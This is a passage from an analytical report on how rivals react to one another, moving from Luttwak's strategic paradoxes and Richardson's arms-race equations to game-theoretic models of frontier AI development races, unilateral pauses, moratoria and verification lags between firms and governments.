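American controls on AI chips may turn out to be an example of this logic, although they are still new. Luttwak's predictions don't always hold in war. American day bombing also forced Germany to build up its defences, but in 1944 American fighters began to fly deeper into Germany and destroyed German day fighters faster than the country could replace them. The bombing became more effective over time because the Germans ran out of the means to react. A planner therefore has to consider how far the opponent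 is able to react, as well as how much he wants to.

*China and Strategic Paradox*, a Claremont Review of Books review of Luttwak's later book on China, describes his "culminating point of resistance". A state's neighbours at first form coalitions against it as it grows stronger, but if it becomes strong enough, they may decide that resistance is hopeless and submit. Reactions to greater success should therefore strengthen up to some point and then collapse.

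### Objections

With this second culminating point, Luttwak's logic can seem to explain any outcome. If neighbours unite against a rising power, that fits the logic. If they submit, the power has passed the culminating point of resistance. If neither happens, some outside change must have outweighed the logic. In *Preparing for One War and Getting Another?*, a US Army War College monograph, Echevarria (2010) finds such outside changes throughout the campaigns that Luttwak cites. Germany's victory over France in 1940 owed much to the Allies' failure to attack German supply columns stuck in traffic jams, and the Red Army halted near Warsaw in 1944 partly because Stalin wanted the Germans to crush the Polish uprising there. Romania left the losing side for the winning one, which is the opposite of joining a coalition against success.

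Luttwak's best defence is that a tendency can be real even when other causes often hide it. Researchers could disprove the predictions about the offset ratio by comparing strong measures with weak ones, or narrow ones with broad ones, and finding no difference. But this defence supports only the modest claim that reactions usually reduce an effect and grow with the harm. The stronger claim, that actions tend to turn into their opposites, needs many more cases in which the effect reversed. Most of the weapons in Luttwak's account became less useful but did not start to help the enemy.

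Echevarria also doubts that there is any paradox. He thinks "if you want peace, prepare for war" is a clever way of saying that you should be strong enough to deter an attack, and that taking a risk to gain an advantage is logical. He is right, but this does little to weaken Luttwak's argument. The bad road is the sensible choice once the general accounts for the enemy's reaction, and Luttwak's warning that people often forget to do this is still useful.

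Echevarria's evidence that enemies adapt less than strategists suppose is more damaging. American officials had claimed that their country's superiority in conventional war was driving its enemies to terrorism and guerrilla fighting. Echevarria points out that most of those enemies were using such methods before the Gulf War of 1991 made the superiority obvious, so the officials had mistaken existing behaviour for a reaction. He adds that organisations find it hard to change, and that a state reacting to one rival also has to consider the others. China's army, for example, has kept modernising towards high-technology conventional war instead of returning to guerrilla methods.

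Even so, smaller adaptations may be enough to blunt a measure. Echevarria grants that America's opponents needn't change radically to find its weak points. He describes reports that Shia militias in Iraq refined roadside bombs and ambushes with training from Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah, then sent the results back for use in further training. So an opponent is likely to adjust the methods he already has, and a planner who looks only for dramatic changes will miss these adjustments.

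Luttwak gives no way of predicting when a measure will lose its effect or where the culminating point lies. The Claremont Review of Books notes that skilful statesmen can move the point, and that stopping too early is also dangerous. The Allies accepted an armistice in 1918 before they had invaded Germany, and arguably suffered for it a generation later. Luttwak was selecting bombing targets in the Pentagon when the US ended the Gulf War with Saddam Hussein still in power. Asked in 2002 whether that had been too soon, he said only that nobody there had objected and that it had felt like the moment to stop.

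The best reply is that a planner can watch for signs even without a date, such as supply lines getting longer, neutral governments meeting with the enemy, or each further gain costing more than the last. This is only a partial answer, because someone deciding whether to impose a sanction for two years or ten needs to estimate how quickly the other side will adapt, and that estimate has to come from evidence about the particular case.

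The most serious danger is that people will use the logic to excuse bad choices. Prins (1988), in *Perverse Paradoxes in the Application of the Paradoxical Logic of Strategy*, attacks Luttwak's argument about nuclear weapons in Europe. Luttwak had suggested that if NATO strengthened its conventional forces to avoid using nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union might, paradoxically, use its own. Prins calls this a non sequitur and accuses Luttwak of smuggling in assumptions and begging questions.

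The missing steps could be that if stronger conventional forces stopped a Soviet attack, Soviet leaders might turn to nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. But that claim needs evidence about how those particular leaders would have behaved, and a comparison with the alternative, in which a weak NATO might have had to use nuclear weapons first. Prins is right that the conclusion doesn't follow from the logic alone. The same fault is worse in Luttwak's 2002 talk, where he said that anyone who gives money to help the victims of war is prolonging war. Some aid has done so, and he mentions the camps that kept Rwandan killers in control of refugees, but a few cases don't show that all aid does.

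Luttwak's account of the bad road offers the best defence against such misuse. Every paradoxical choice has a drawback that the planner can roughly estimate and an uncertain benefit that depends on how a specific opponent reacts. Anyone who recommends the worse-looking option should be able to say who will react, how, and why the benefit should outweigh the drawback.

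## Arms race models and the direction in which rivals react

Luttwak's logic concerns how an opponent makes a measure less effective over time. A planner also needs to know whether the opponent will respond to more effort by increasing its own effort or reducing it. If a government instead stops building missiles, its rival may feel safer and stop too, or may see a chance to get ahead. A mathematical model of arms races, about a century old, lets us state the difference between these reactions exactly.

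### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a British physicist and a Quaker, known in his lifetime mainly for his work on the mathematics of weather. While serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, he began to describe the causes of war in equations. According to *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020), his equations captured a common view of how that war had started.

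In the model, x is the level of arms of country X, and y is the level of arms of country Y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a country's arms grow or shrink. For X, this rate depends on three things.

- Reaction (ky): X adds arms in response to Y's, and k measures how strongly. Before 1914 Britain had a rule of this kind, which was to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.
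- Fatigue (−ax): arms cost money and effort, so the more X has, the harder it is to add to them or even keep them up.
- Grievance (g): a constant push that doesn't depend on Y's arms, such as a claim to territory.

The terms l, b and h do the same for Y. Arms stop changing when both speeds are zero, and solving the equations for that case gives

x = (bg + kh) ÷ (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) ÷ (ab − kl)

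When both sides react positively, they settle at these levels only if ab is greater than kl. Suppose X adds one unit of arms. Y eventually adds l/b units in response, and X then adds (k/a) × (l/b) units. If kl is smaller than ab, each round is smaller than the one before and the race dies down. If kl is larger, each round is bigger and both sides' arms grow without limit. Richardson suggested that such growth could end in war, though Smith points out that it could also end in bankruptcy.

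Three countries can get into an arms race even if any two of them would not. Suppose each has a fatigue of 1 and reacts to each rival's arms with a strength of 0.6. Any pair is stable, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 is less than 1. But when all three interact, each reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2, which is greater than its fatigue of 1.

Slow reactions can also destabilize a pair of rivals whose arms levels would otherwise be stable. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction time to a more elaborate version of the model. Once the delay passes a critical length, arms levels can start to rise and fall repeatedly.

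Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Later writers derived similar equations for governments that do think, so we can't tell how rational the two sides are from the form of the equations.

### Complements and substitutes

Take k = l = 0.5, a = b = 1 and g = h = 10. If neither side reacted to the other, each would settle at 10. With the reactions, each settles at 20, so half of each side's arms exist only because of the other's.

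Now suppose X drops a territorial claim and its g falls from 10 to 5. X settles at 13.3, and Y falls to 16.7 in response to X's restraint, although Y's own grievance has not changed.

Y's response takes time. If t is in years, X has made about half of its eventual cut after one year, but Y has made only a fifth of its own. If X's government judged Y's response at that point, it would see its own arms at 16.7 and Y's at 19.3, and might conclude that its restraint had failed.

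Richardson assumed that each side arms more when the other does. If l is instead −0.5, Y does less when X does more, so the same cut by X raises Y from 4 to 6. The table also includes the case in which Y ignores X.

| Y's reaction to X (l) | X and Y before X's cut | X and Y after X's cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 and 20 | 13.3 and 16.7 |
| 0 | 15 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| −0.5 | 12 and 4 | 8 and 6 |

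Economists who study competing companies call X's effort a strategic complement for Y if Y responds to more effort by X with more of its own, and a strategic substitute if Y responds with less. The two sides can react in different directions, as in the bottom row, where X still raises its effort when Y does, but Y cuts its effort when X raises its own.

If X's goal is to lower the total amount of arms, the offset ratio is −l/b, because Y's arms change by l/b units for every unit that X's change once both sides have settled. In this example, the ratio is 50% with substitutes, because Y adds 2 units when X cuts 4, and −50% with complements, because Y also cuts its arms, by half as much as X.

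X loses ground in every row of the table, which matters if X cares about its lead. Even when Y reciprocates, it cuts by only half as much as X. A frontier developer considering a unilateral slowdown could face the same trade-off between total effort and relative position.

Complements are easy to understand, since a threatened country wants to defend itself. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter explained how the opposite could happen. In an "action-inaction" sequence, one side's programme is so large that the other decides a reply isn't worth the cost. In an "inaction-reaction" sequence, one side expects the other to stand still and so sees a chance to gain an advantage cheaply.

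The direction in which a rival reacts may also change with the size of the gap between the two sides. Luttwak's culminating point of resistance implies that neighbours arm against a growing power until they decide that resistance is hopeless, so complements turn into substitutes. Linear equations like Richardson's can't represent this reversal. Game theorists have since studied models in which the direction depends on how much both sides fear a shared disaster.

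### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, gives an explanation for complements that requires no hostility on either side. The steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make others less safe, because no higher authority protects states from one another. One of his examples is a 1903 British army memorandum on rival railways, in which both sides build and neither ends up better off.

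Jervis argued that the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and on whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. These two conditions combine to give four situations.

| | Others can tell defence from offence | Others can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Defending is easier | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone | Preparations cause alarm, but states can be safe with modest forces |
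| Attacking is easier | A peaceful state can show that it is peaceful, but an aggressor has good chances | Every preparation looks like a threat, and striking first may pay |

A planner can use this table before making a move. Concrete bunkers on a border that is easy to defend should draw little reaction. Mobile tank divisions may draw a strong one, even if the government buying them only wants to protect itself.

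Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that states are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then need expensive forces to deter one another, and the wars that still happen are long and destructive. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and smaller. The argument concerns how much states lose from their rivalry, so a large attacking advantage could still make them react sharply to each other.

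### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In a 1976 book, Jervis contrasted two explanations of how governments misjudge each other's reactions. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe them as opposite in substance but similar in kind. In each, a government adopts a policy that it wrongly believes will make the other side comply.

In the spiral model, a government threatens a rival that mainly wants to be safe, expecting it to back down. The rival instead takes the threat as proof of hostile intentions and arms itself or threatens back. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions to a rival that wants to expand, expecting to satisfy it, but the rival concludes that further demands will succeed too. Advice that is right for one kind of rival is therefore dangerous with the other.

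Several conditions favour the spiral model:

- The rival wants security more than expansion.
- It can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.
- Whoever attacks first has an advantage.
- Each side thinks its own peaceful intentions are obvious, and so reads the other's arming as aggression.

The deterrence model fits better when the rival wants to expand whatever others do and holds back only because of the losses or risks it expects. Concessions then reduce those losses and risks, and a visible willingness to fight increases them.

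A planner will usually struggle to tell the two kinds of rival apart, since a frightened government and an ambitious one may both be building missiles. Reducing the threat should distinguish them, because the frightened one then has a reason to slow down. The former US defence official Paul C. Warnke proposed something close to this test in 1975. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), written by his grandson, recounts that he wanted the US to suspend many of its nuclear modernisation programmes and to go further only if the Soviet Union froze its own build-up. The worked example suggests giving such a test more than a year.

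The two models don't map exactly onto complements and substitutes, because Richardson's equations are about weapons and the deterrence model is mostly about conduct. A state may respond to a rival's new weapons by buying more of its own and also become more careful about starting a war. The planner has to decide which reaction the plan depends on.

Scholars also disagree about how much misjudgement a spiral needs. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, since states that want only security can still end up competing. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera says that states in security dilemma spirals knowingly take defensive measures that threaten others. He distinguishes these spirals from two other types, which have different causes and cures. So better information about a rival's intentions won't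 stop every spiral, which fits Clausewitz's argument that sound reasoning can drive two opponents towards extremes.

### McNamara's action and reaction

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, gave the best-known account of a nuclear arms race in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech in San Francisco in September 1967 (McNamara, 1967). He said that American planners had to assume "a worst plausible case" about Soviet forces and be able to cope with it. The Soviet Union had the same reason to be cautious, so each side would build forces to counter what the other might do.

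McNamara said that even actions that either side might realistically take "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", as Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). He was thinking mainly of a heavy defence against ballistic missiles. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he expected the Soviets to add enough offensive forces to cancel the American advantage, an offset ratio of 100%.

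McNamara had once followed the worst-case rule himself. In December 1962 he advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it".

Many arms control advocates went further and held that the US regularly overestimated Soviet plans, built too much in response and so drove the race. Wohlstetter tested this claim by comparing 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, taken from the defence secretaries' annual statements between 1962 and 1971, with what the Soviets had deployed by the target dates. Each forecast gave a range.

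| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Middle of range too high | Average middle of range, as share of actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

Even the top of the forecast range exceeded the actual figure in only 9 of the 51 cases. The errors were larger for forces the Soviets had not yet started building. The actual increase in intercontinental missiles averaged three times the middle forecast.

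Wohlstetter (1974), in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, showed that the US had not been racing in the ordinary sense. Adjusted for inflation, its budget for strategic forces fell from more than $19 billion in the peak years around 1960 to under $7 billion in 1974. Soviet spending rose steadily over a long period that included this decline. He thought the word "race" made little sense for two sides moving in different directions.

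The forecasts refute the claim that the US always overestimated, but they are weaker evidence against reactions in general, because Richardson's equations allow the two sides to move in opposite directions for a while. In the earlier example, where both sides settle at 20, if X starts at 30 and Y at 5, X falls to about 21 in the first year while Y rises to about 16, even though each is reacting positively to the other. The US started the 1960s far ahead, so falling American and rising Soviet spending could be complements approaching a balance, or they could be substitutes.

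In a reply printed after Wohlstetter's second article, Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone objected that he had counted missiles and bombers but left out the forecasts that had justified the largest American programmes. In 1967, for example, the Pentagon assumed in its planning that the Soviets would have missile defences around their major cities by the early 1970s, but they built them only around Moscow. This forecast helped to justify putting several warheads, each with its own target, on a single American missile.

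Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official, described the same episode in another reply. He recalled estimates of about 2,000 long-range Soviet interceptors and several thousand short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviets had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no identifiable short-range ones. On his account, the US built multiple warheads to get through the expected defence, and the Soviets then abandoned most of it because it wouldn't work against those warheads.

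If Nitze was right, a single exchange produced reactions in both directions. The United States added warheads because it expected Soviet defences, and the Soviet Union built fewer defences because of those warheads. Total budgets would not show either reaction. McNamara would then have been right that each side influenced the other's plans, but wrong that one side's action necessarily produces a matching increase by the other. Wohlstetter had noted that McNamara himself argued against a heavy missile defence because Soviet forces were growing, which meant doing less in response to a Soviet increase.

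### Politics at home

McNamara ended his speech against missile defence by announcing that the US would build a limited system, officially to defend against China. He faced domestic pressure to build one. According to the U.S. State Department's official history, he told President Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system. Officials also predicted that if a system protected only some cities, residents of the others would demand the same protection.

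Some researchers therefore think that arms programmes mostly have domestic causes, such as rivalry between the army and navy or the influence of manufacturers. Smith cites Dieter Senghaas, who called the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". In Richardson's model, this view means that the reaction terms are close to zero and armament depends almost entirely on grievance and fatigue.

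Krepon also quotes Harold Brown, a later US defence secretary, who similarly said that the Soviets kept adding weapons whether the US was adding them or slowing down. If that was true, American restraint would have saved money without changing how much the Soviets built. Brown's remark doesn't show whether the cause was politics inside the Soviet Union or a fixed ambition to catch up.

Wohlstetter accepted that bureaucracies matter but doubted that they explain an arms spiral. Other parts of the government compete for the same money, and officials tend to react slowly. Domestic and foreign causes can also work together, since a rival's new weapon gives an air force a better argument for the bomber it already wanted. The outcome then depends on the budget and who is in office as well as on the rival's action, so the reaction may be large one year and absent the next.

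### What statistical tests found

Richardson tested his equations on military spending between 1908 and 1914, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Lecture notes from Florida State University show his method. He assumed that the two alliances had the same reaction and fatigue terms (k = l and a = b), so that adding the equations gives

d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

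If Richardson's model is right, plotting the growth of combined spending against its level should give a straight line. Richardson took the rapid growth before 1914 as support for the model, though he noted that other wars had begun without an arms race.

However, the slope of the line gives only k − a. A slope of 0.3 could mean that the alliances were reacting to each other, with k = 1.3 and a = 1. It could also mean that k was 0 and a was −0.3, in which case each side's spending fed its own growth and neither side reacted to the other. Smith points out that, more generally, domestic pressures or a common reaction to some third country can produce the same growth as an arms race.

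Later researchers estimated the equations separately for each country, usually from yearly data. They had to choose how to measure arms, how long a reaction takes and what else to control for, such as national income. Spending in one year also strongly predicts spending in the next, which leaves less for the rival's behaviour to explain. Even the exchange rate used to compare two budgets can change the result. A test may therefore fail because of one of these choices rather than because the model is wrong, and a researcher can keep changing them until the model appears to work.

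Smith reports that most surveys of this research, including one he co-wrote in 2007, find only limited evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. Rivals may still react to each other, because a reaction that changes from year to year or takes the form of a different weapon would be hard to detect in spending data. But given this limited evidence, a planner can't take a typical reaction strength from past arms races and apply it to a new rival.

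India and Pakistan offered better evidence than most pairs of rivals that countries react to each other's military spending. From 1962 to 1997 their spending, in constant dollars, fitted a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction. The pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, about the time both countries went nuclear, so a forecast based on it for the next few years would probably have been wrong.

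## Game theory of AI races and unilateral pauses

Richardson's equations take the strength of each side's reaction as given. Game theorists try to derive that strength from what each side wants and what it can see the other doing. They look for equilibria, in which no player would gain by changing its own choice alone. A frontier developer considering a unilateral slowdown needs to know whether there is an equilibrium in which rivals slow down too, and whether there is also one in which they keep racing.

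### A race with a single move

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest formal model of an AI race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, so e measures the enmity between teams.

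Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing a rival win. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team picks s = 0.5, and a disaster happens half the time. With five teams the risk is 80%. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

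The risk rises from 50% to 67% when the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, and it is also 67% when they know each other's too. A team that finds out it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

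Both models leave out time. Each team in the 2013 race model picks its safety level once, without seeing what the others pick, and no team can slow down, watch what its rivals do and speed up again. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could add a dynamic process. Without one, a planner can't use the model to predict whether one team's slowdown would lead others to slow down too.

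### Pacing against a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously watch and respond to each other. Each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and the institutions around it, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

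There is no risk while neither firm is above the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits strikes at hazard rate λ. Firms pace when they move along the threshold at speed g.

A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

Here α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

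Suppose λ is constant above the threshold and both firms start on it. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without risk. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard lowers the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate r would. Adding up all future profits gives

value of pacing together = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

value of racing together = 1 ÷ (r + λ − (α − β))

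Pacing is worth more if it has the smaller denominator. The discount rate cancels, which leaves

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both pace. If α − β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, this equals 0.1, so the firms do better by pacing together once the hazard exceeds 0.1 a year, which is about a 9.5% chance of disaster each year.

An example with invented values, α = 0.5, β = 0.3, r = 0.3 and λ = 0.15, shows why they may race anyway. The table gives the value of a firm's future profits, as a multiple of its present annual profit, if each firm sticks to one course forever.

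| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 5 | 2 |
| Firm races | 10 | 4 |

If the firms had to choose once and for all, each would race whatever the other did, and both would get 4 instead of 5. Dasdan (2025) claims in a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, that AI development has this structure. But when firms can see each other's progress, a firm that starts racing gets 4 rather than 10, because its rival responds at once by racing too. Each firm does better by pacing for 5, so pacing together is an equilibrium.

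Racing together is also an equilibrium. If its rival will race whatever happens, a firm that slows down cuts its own payoff from 4 to 2 without making the world safer, because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. The slowdown fails even though the rival doesn't change its behaviour.

There are three regions, depending on the hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), here 0.1, there is only racing. A firm that always races faces the same risk as in a joint race and earns at least as much, whatever its rival does, so no promise of pacing can hold it back.
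- Between 0.1 and (1 − g)α, here 0.25, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The two firms' speeds are strategic complements.
- Above 0.25, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races can remove the risk for a while by pacing until the rival catches up. This costs it (1 − g)α in profit growth, which is now less than the hazard it avoids.

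The two cutoffs differ because a firm that slows down alone still loses β from its rival's progress. The more rivals can hurt each other's profits, the wider the region in which they might either pace or race.

The model doesn't determine which equilibrium the firms reach in the middle region. In an example by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead tries slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival is willing to pace, both then pace permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the slowdown costs the leader about 1.5% of the value of its future profits, so racing is the better choice for a leader that is sure its rival won't reciprocate.

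The firms must also start close enough to the threshold, because existing models stay dangerous and profits don't grow while safety work catches up. With the numbers above, two equal firms that needed to pause for more than about a year would rather keep racing, even though they would have paced had they started at the threshold.

Faster safety research favors pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.1, so pacing becomes the only equilibrium at a hazard of 0.15. The effect is this strong because the hazard is constant. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a race can remain an equilibrium however close g gets to 1.

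### When rivals can't see each other at once

Frontier developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice a burst of speed until later. Suppose it notices after L years and then races too. With the same numbers, a firm that breaks away from joint pacing gets

10 − 6e^(−0.1L)

The payoff from defecting is 4 if the rival notices at once. It exceeds 5, the value of pacing, if the rival takes longer than about 1.8 years to notice (the lag L), so joint pacing is then not an equilibrium.

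If the hazard is 0.11 instead of 0.15, the limit on the lag falls from 1.8 years to about four months, which is harder to meet. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. Above the upper cutoff, pacing and racing are both equilibria at any lag.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), differs in that a firm that stops can never resume and only development is dangerous, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped. The hazard rises as the technology advances. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the technology never advances past a certain level in any equilibrium.

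The ceiling is the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stood still. Whichever firm stops first there therefore knows that the other will see it and stop immediately too, and neither wants to go on.

This is still much further than the firms would go if they could commit to a common limit. With the profit function above, a firm deciding alone stops when the hazard reaches α, whereas the two together would want to stop at α − β. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 a year and grows continuously at 20% a year, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3 as before. A common limit would stop development after 3.5 years, with a 39% chance that disaster had struck by then. If the firms instead compete with good information about each other, they stop after 8 years, with an 86% chance of disaster by then.

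Even that ceiling can disappear if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind and bears the rising risk until its rival finds out, so if detection takes too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops. In one of the paper's examples, this equilibrium exists only if the average delay exceeds 15 years, but that example assumes a hazard rate of 1 per year, which means about a 63% chance of disaster in the first year.

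If news travels fast enough, both firms eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first. The race therefore continues past the ceiling for a time that shrinks roughly in proportion to the average news delay.

### Trust in a rival's rationality

So far each firm has been sure that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. They assume a constant hazard high enough that two rational firms would both want to stop immediately, if each could be sure of the other. How much trust a firm has in its rival then decides the outcome:

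- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- With medium trust, rational firms may all stop at once, or all race forever.
- With high trust, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival is too likely to hold out until someone else stops. Two rational firms may still race forever, but this puts an upper limit on the probability, which shrinks with the square of the odds that a rival is rational. At double the odds needed to enter this zone, the limit is 25%.

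The boundaries move with the speed of detection. The table applies their formulas to their example, counting time in years.

| Average time to notice a stop | Low trust: chance that the rival is rational is below | High trust: chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 year | 11% | 11% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |

Suppose two firms each see a one-in-twelve chance (8.3%) that the other is rational. If it takes three years to notice a stop, they have medium trust and might both stop. If better monitoring cuts this to two years or one, they have low trust and will certainly race. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay falls to about six months.

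More transparency can undermine a plan for two firms to stop on the same day. Each is tempted to carry on, check whether the other really stopped, and only then stop too. The faster the news arrives, the less a firm loses by waiting to check. But if the news is very fast, a firm is willing to stop first because it knows a rational rival will soon see this and follow.

The trust levels in the table look easy to reach mainly because the hazard in the example is so high that racing is almost worthless. At a hazard of 0.6 a year and a two-year delay, the formulas count any trust level below 38% as low. The reversal also requires a rival who might never stop, since faster news only helps among firms certain of each other's rationality.

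### Two governments considering a moratorium

Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the US and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models governments directly. Two states each choose to race or to pause development of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. The paper expresses the cost of a catastrophe as a multiple of the gain from a safe win.

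For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| | Cost at which a state pauses if the other pauses | Cost at which it pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, but a lead counts for less | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, if the loss from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the gain, both states race. If it is more than 8.9 times the gain, both pause out of self-interest. In between, each pauses only if it expects the other to, as in the middle region for firms.

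Unequal states can behave differently. If one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. This happens even though both governments think a catastrophe would be worse than losing.

Roussel and colleagues think that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, because experts and the public worry more about losing control of AI. Surveys and open letters are weak evidence of what a government would do, however, and the model makes pausing look too cheap. A state that pauses in it can still win the race, only more slowly and with no risk. A real moratorium would postpone the benefits for everyone, and so would need a higher cost of catastrophe to be in a state's interest. (The paper has not been through peer review, and two of its authors work at the Future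 of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.)

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite, that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to race. All players suffer the same disaster, so the loss cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. That is correct if the disaster is equally likely either way, for instance because a rival will deploy regardless. The size does matter to a player whose restraint makes the disaster less likely, so it affects the decision of a leader, who sets the risk, but not of a follower.

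How long a leader can pause without losing its lead depends on how fast others catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge spreading from the leader. That contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. A follower with the leader's computing power would need only 4.4 months.

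A mutual pause also has a time limit. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner. In Gan's example, the time the follower needs shrinks from 12 months to 5.7 after two years. Catching a cheat in time therefore gets more expensive, and after about 19 months monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan took the inputs from a scenario and didn't estimate them, so the direction of these changes is more useful than the exact timings.

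### Deterrence by sabotage

A government could also threaten to stop a rival's project by force. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals, one by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang and one by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In both, the US and China would each threaten to sabotage or destroy the other's data centres to keep it from racing.

In the firms' example, such a threat could allow pacing to hold at longer detection lags. A firm that broke away from pacing got 10 − 6e^(−0.1L), because it still had the profits of a joint race after detection. If sabotage were certain to wipe out those profits, the longest lag at which pacing holds would rise from 1.8 years to 6.9, or to 4.7 if sabotage worked half the time.

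The main objection is that a government has to recognise a dangerous project before it is too late to stop it, and then be willing to attack. The threat to race is believable because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races. But bombing a data centre may start a war, so a rival may doubt that anyone would do it. If a government attacks early to remove that doubt, it may hit a project that was never a threat, and its rival will prepare for the next attack. Gan also cites Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who note that technological advances can make deterrence temporary.

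Sabotage threats could also make inspections harder to agree on, because inspectors need to know where the data centres are, and that information would also help anyone planning to destroy them. Gan's monitoring costs don't include this danger.

### What the results depend on

Most of these models have two players. In the 2013 race model, more teams usually mean more danger. The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more firms, because each firm that stops knows the remaining firms will see that it has. Trusting several rivals is harder than trusting one. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of being rational, the chance that all five are is 59%, and one firm that never stops is enough for the risk to remain.

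The firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models are also identical, apart from any lead one may have. In a more general version of the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, pacing can last only if every firm prefers it to a joint race. If one firm in the earlier example gains more from its own progress, with α = 0.7 instead of 0.5, its lower cutoff rises from 0.1 to 0.2. That is above the hazard of 0.15, so the firm races, and its rival's best reply is to race too.

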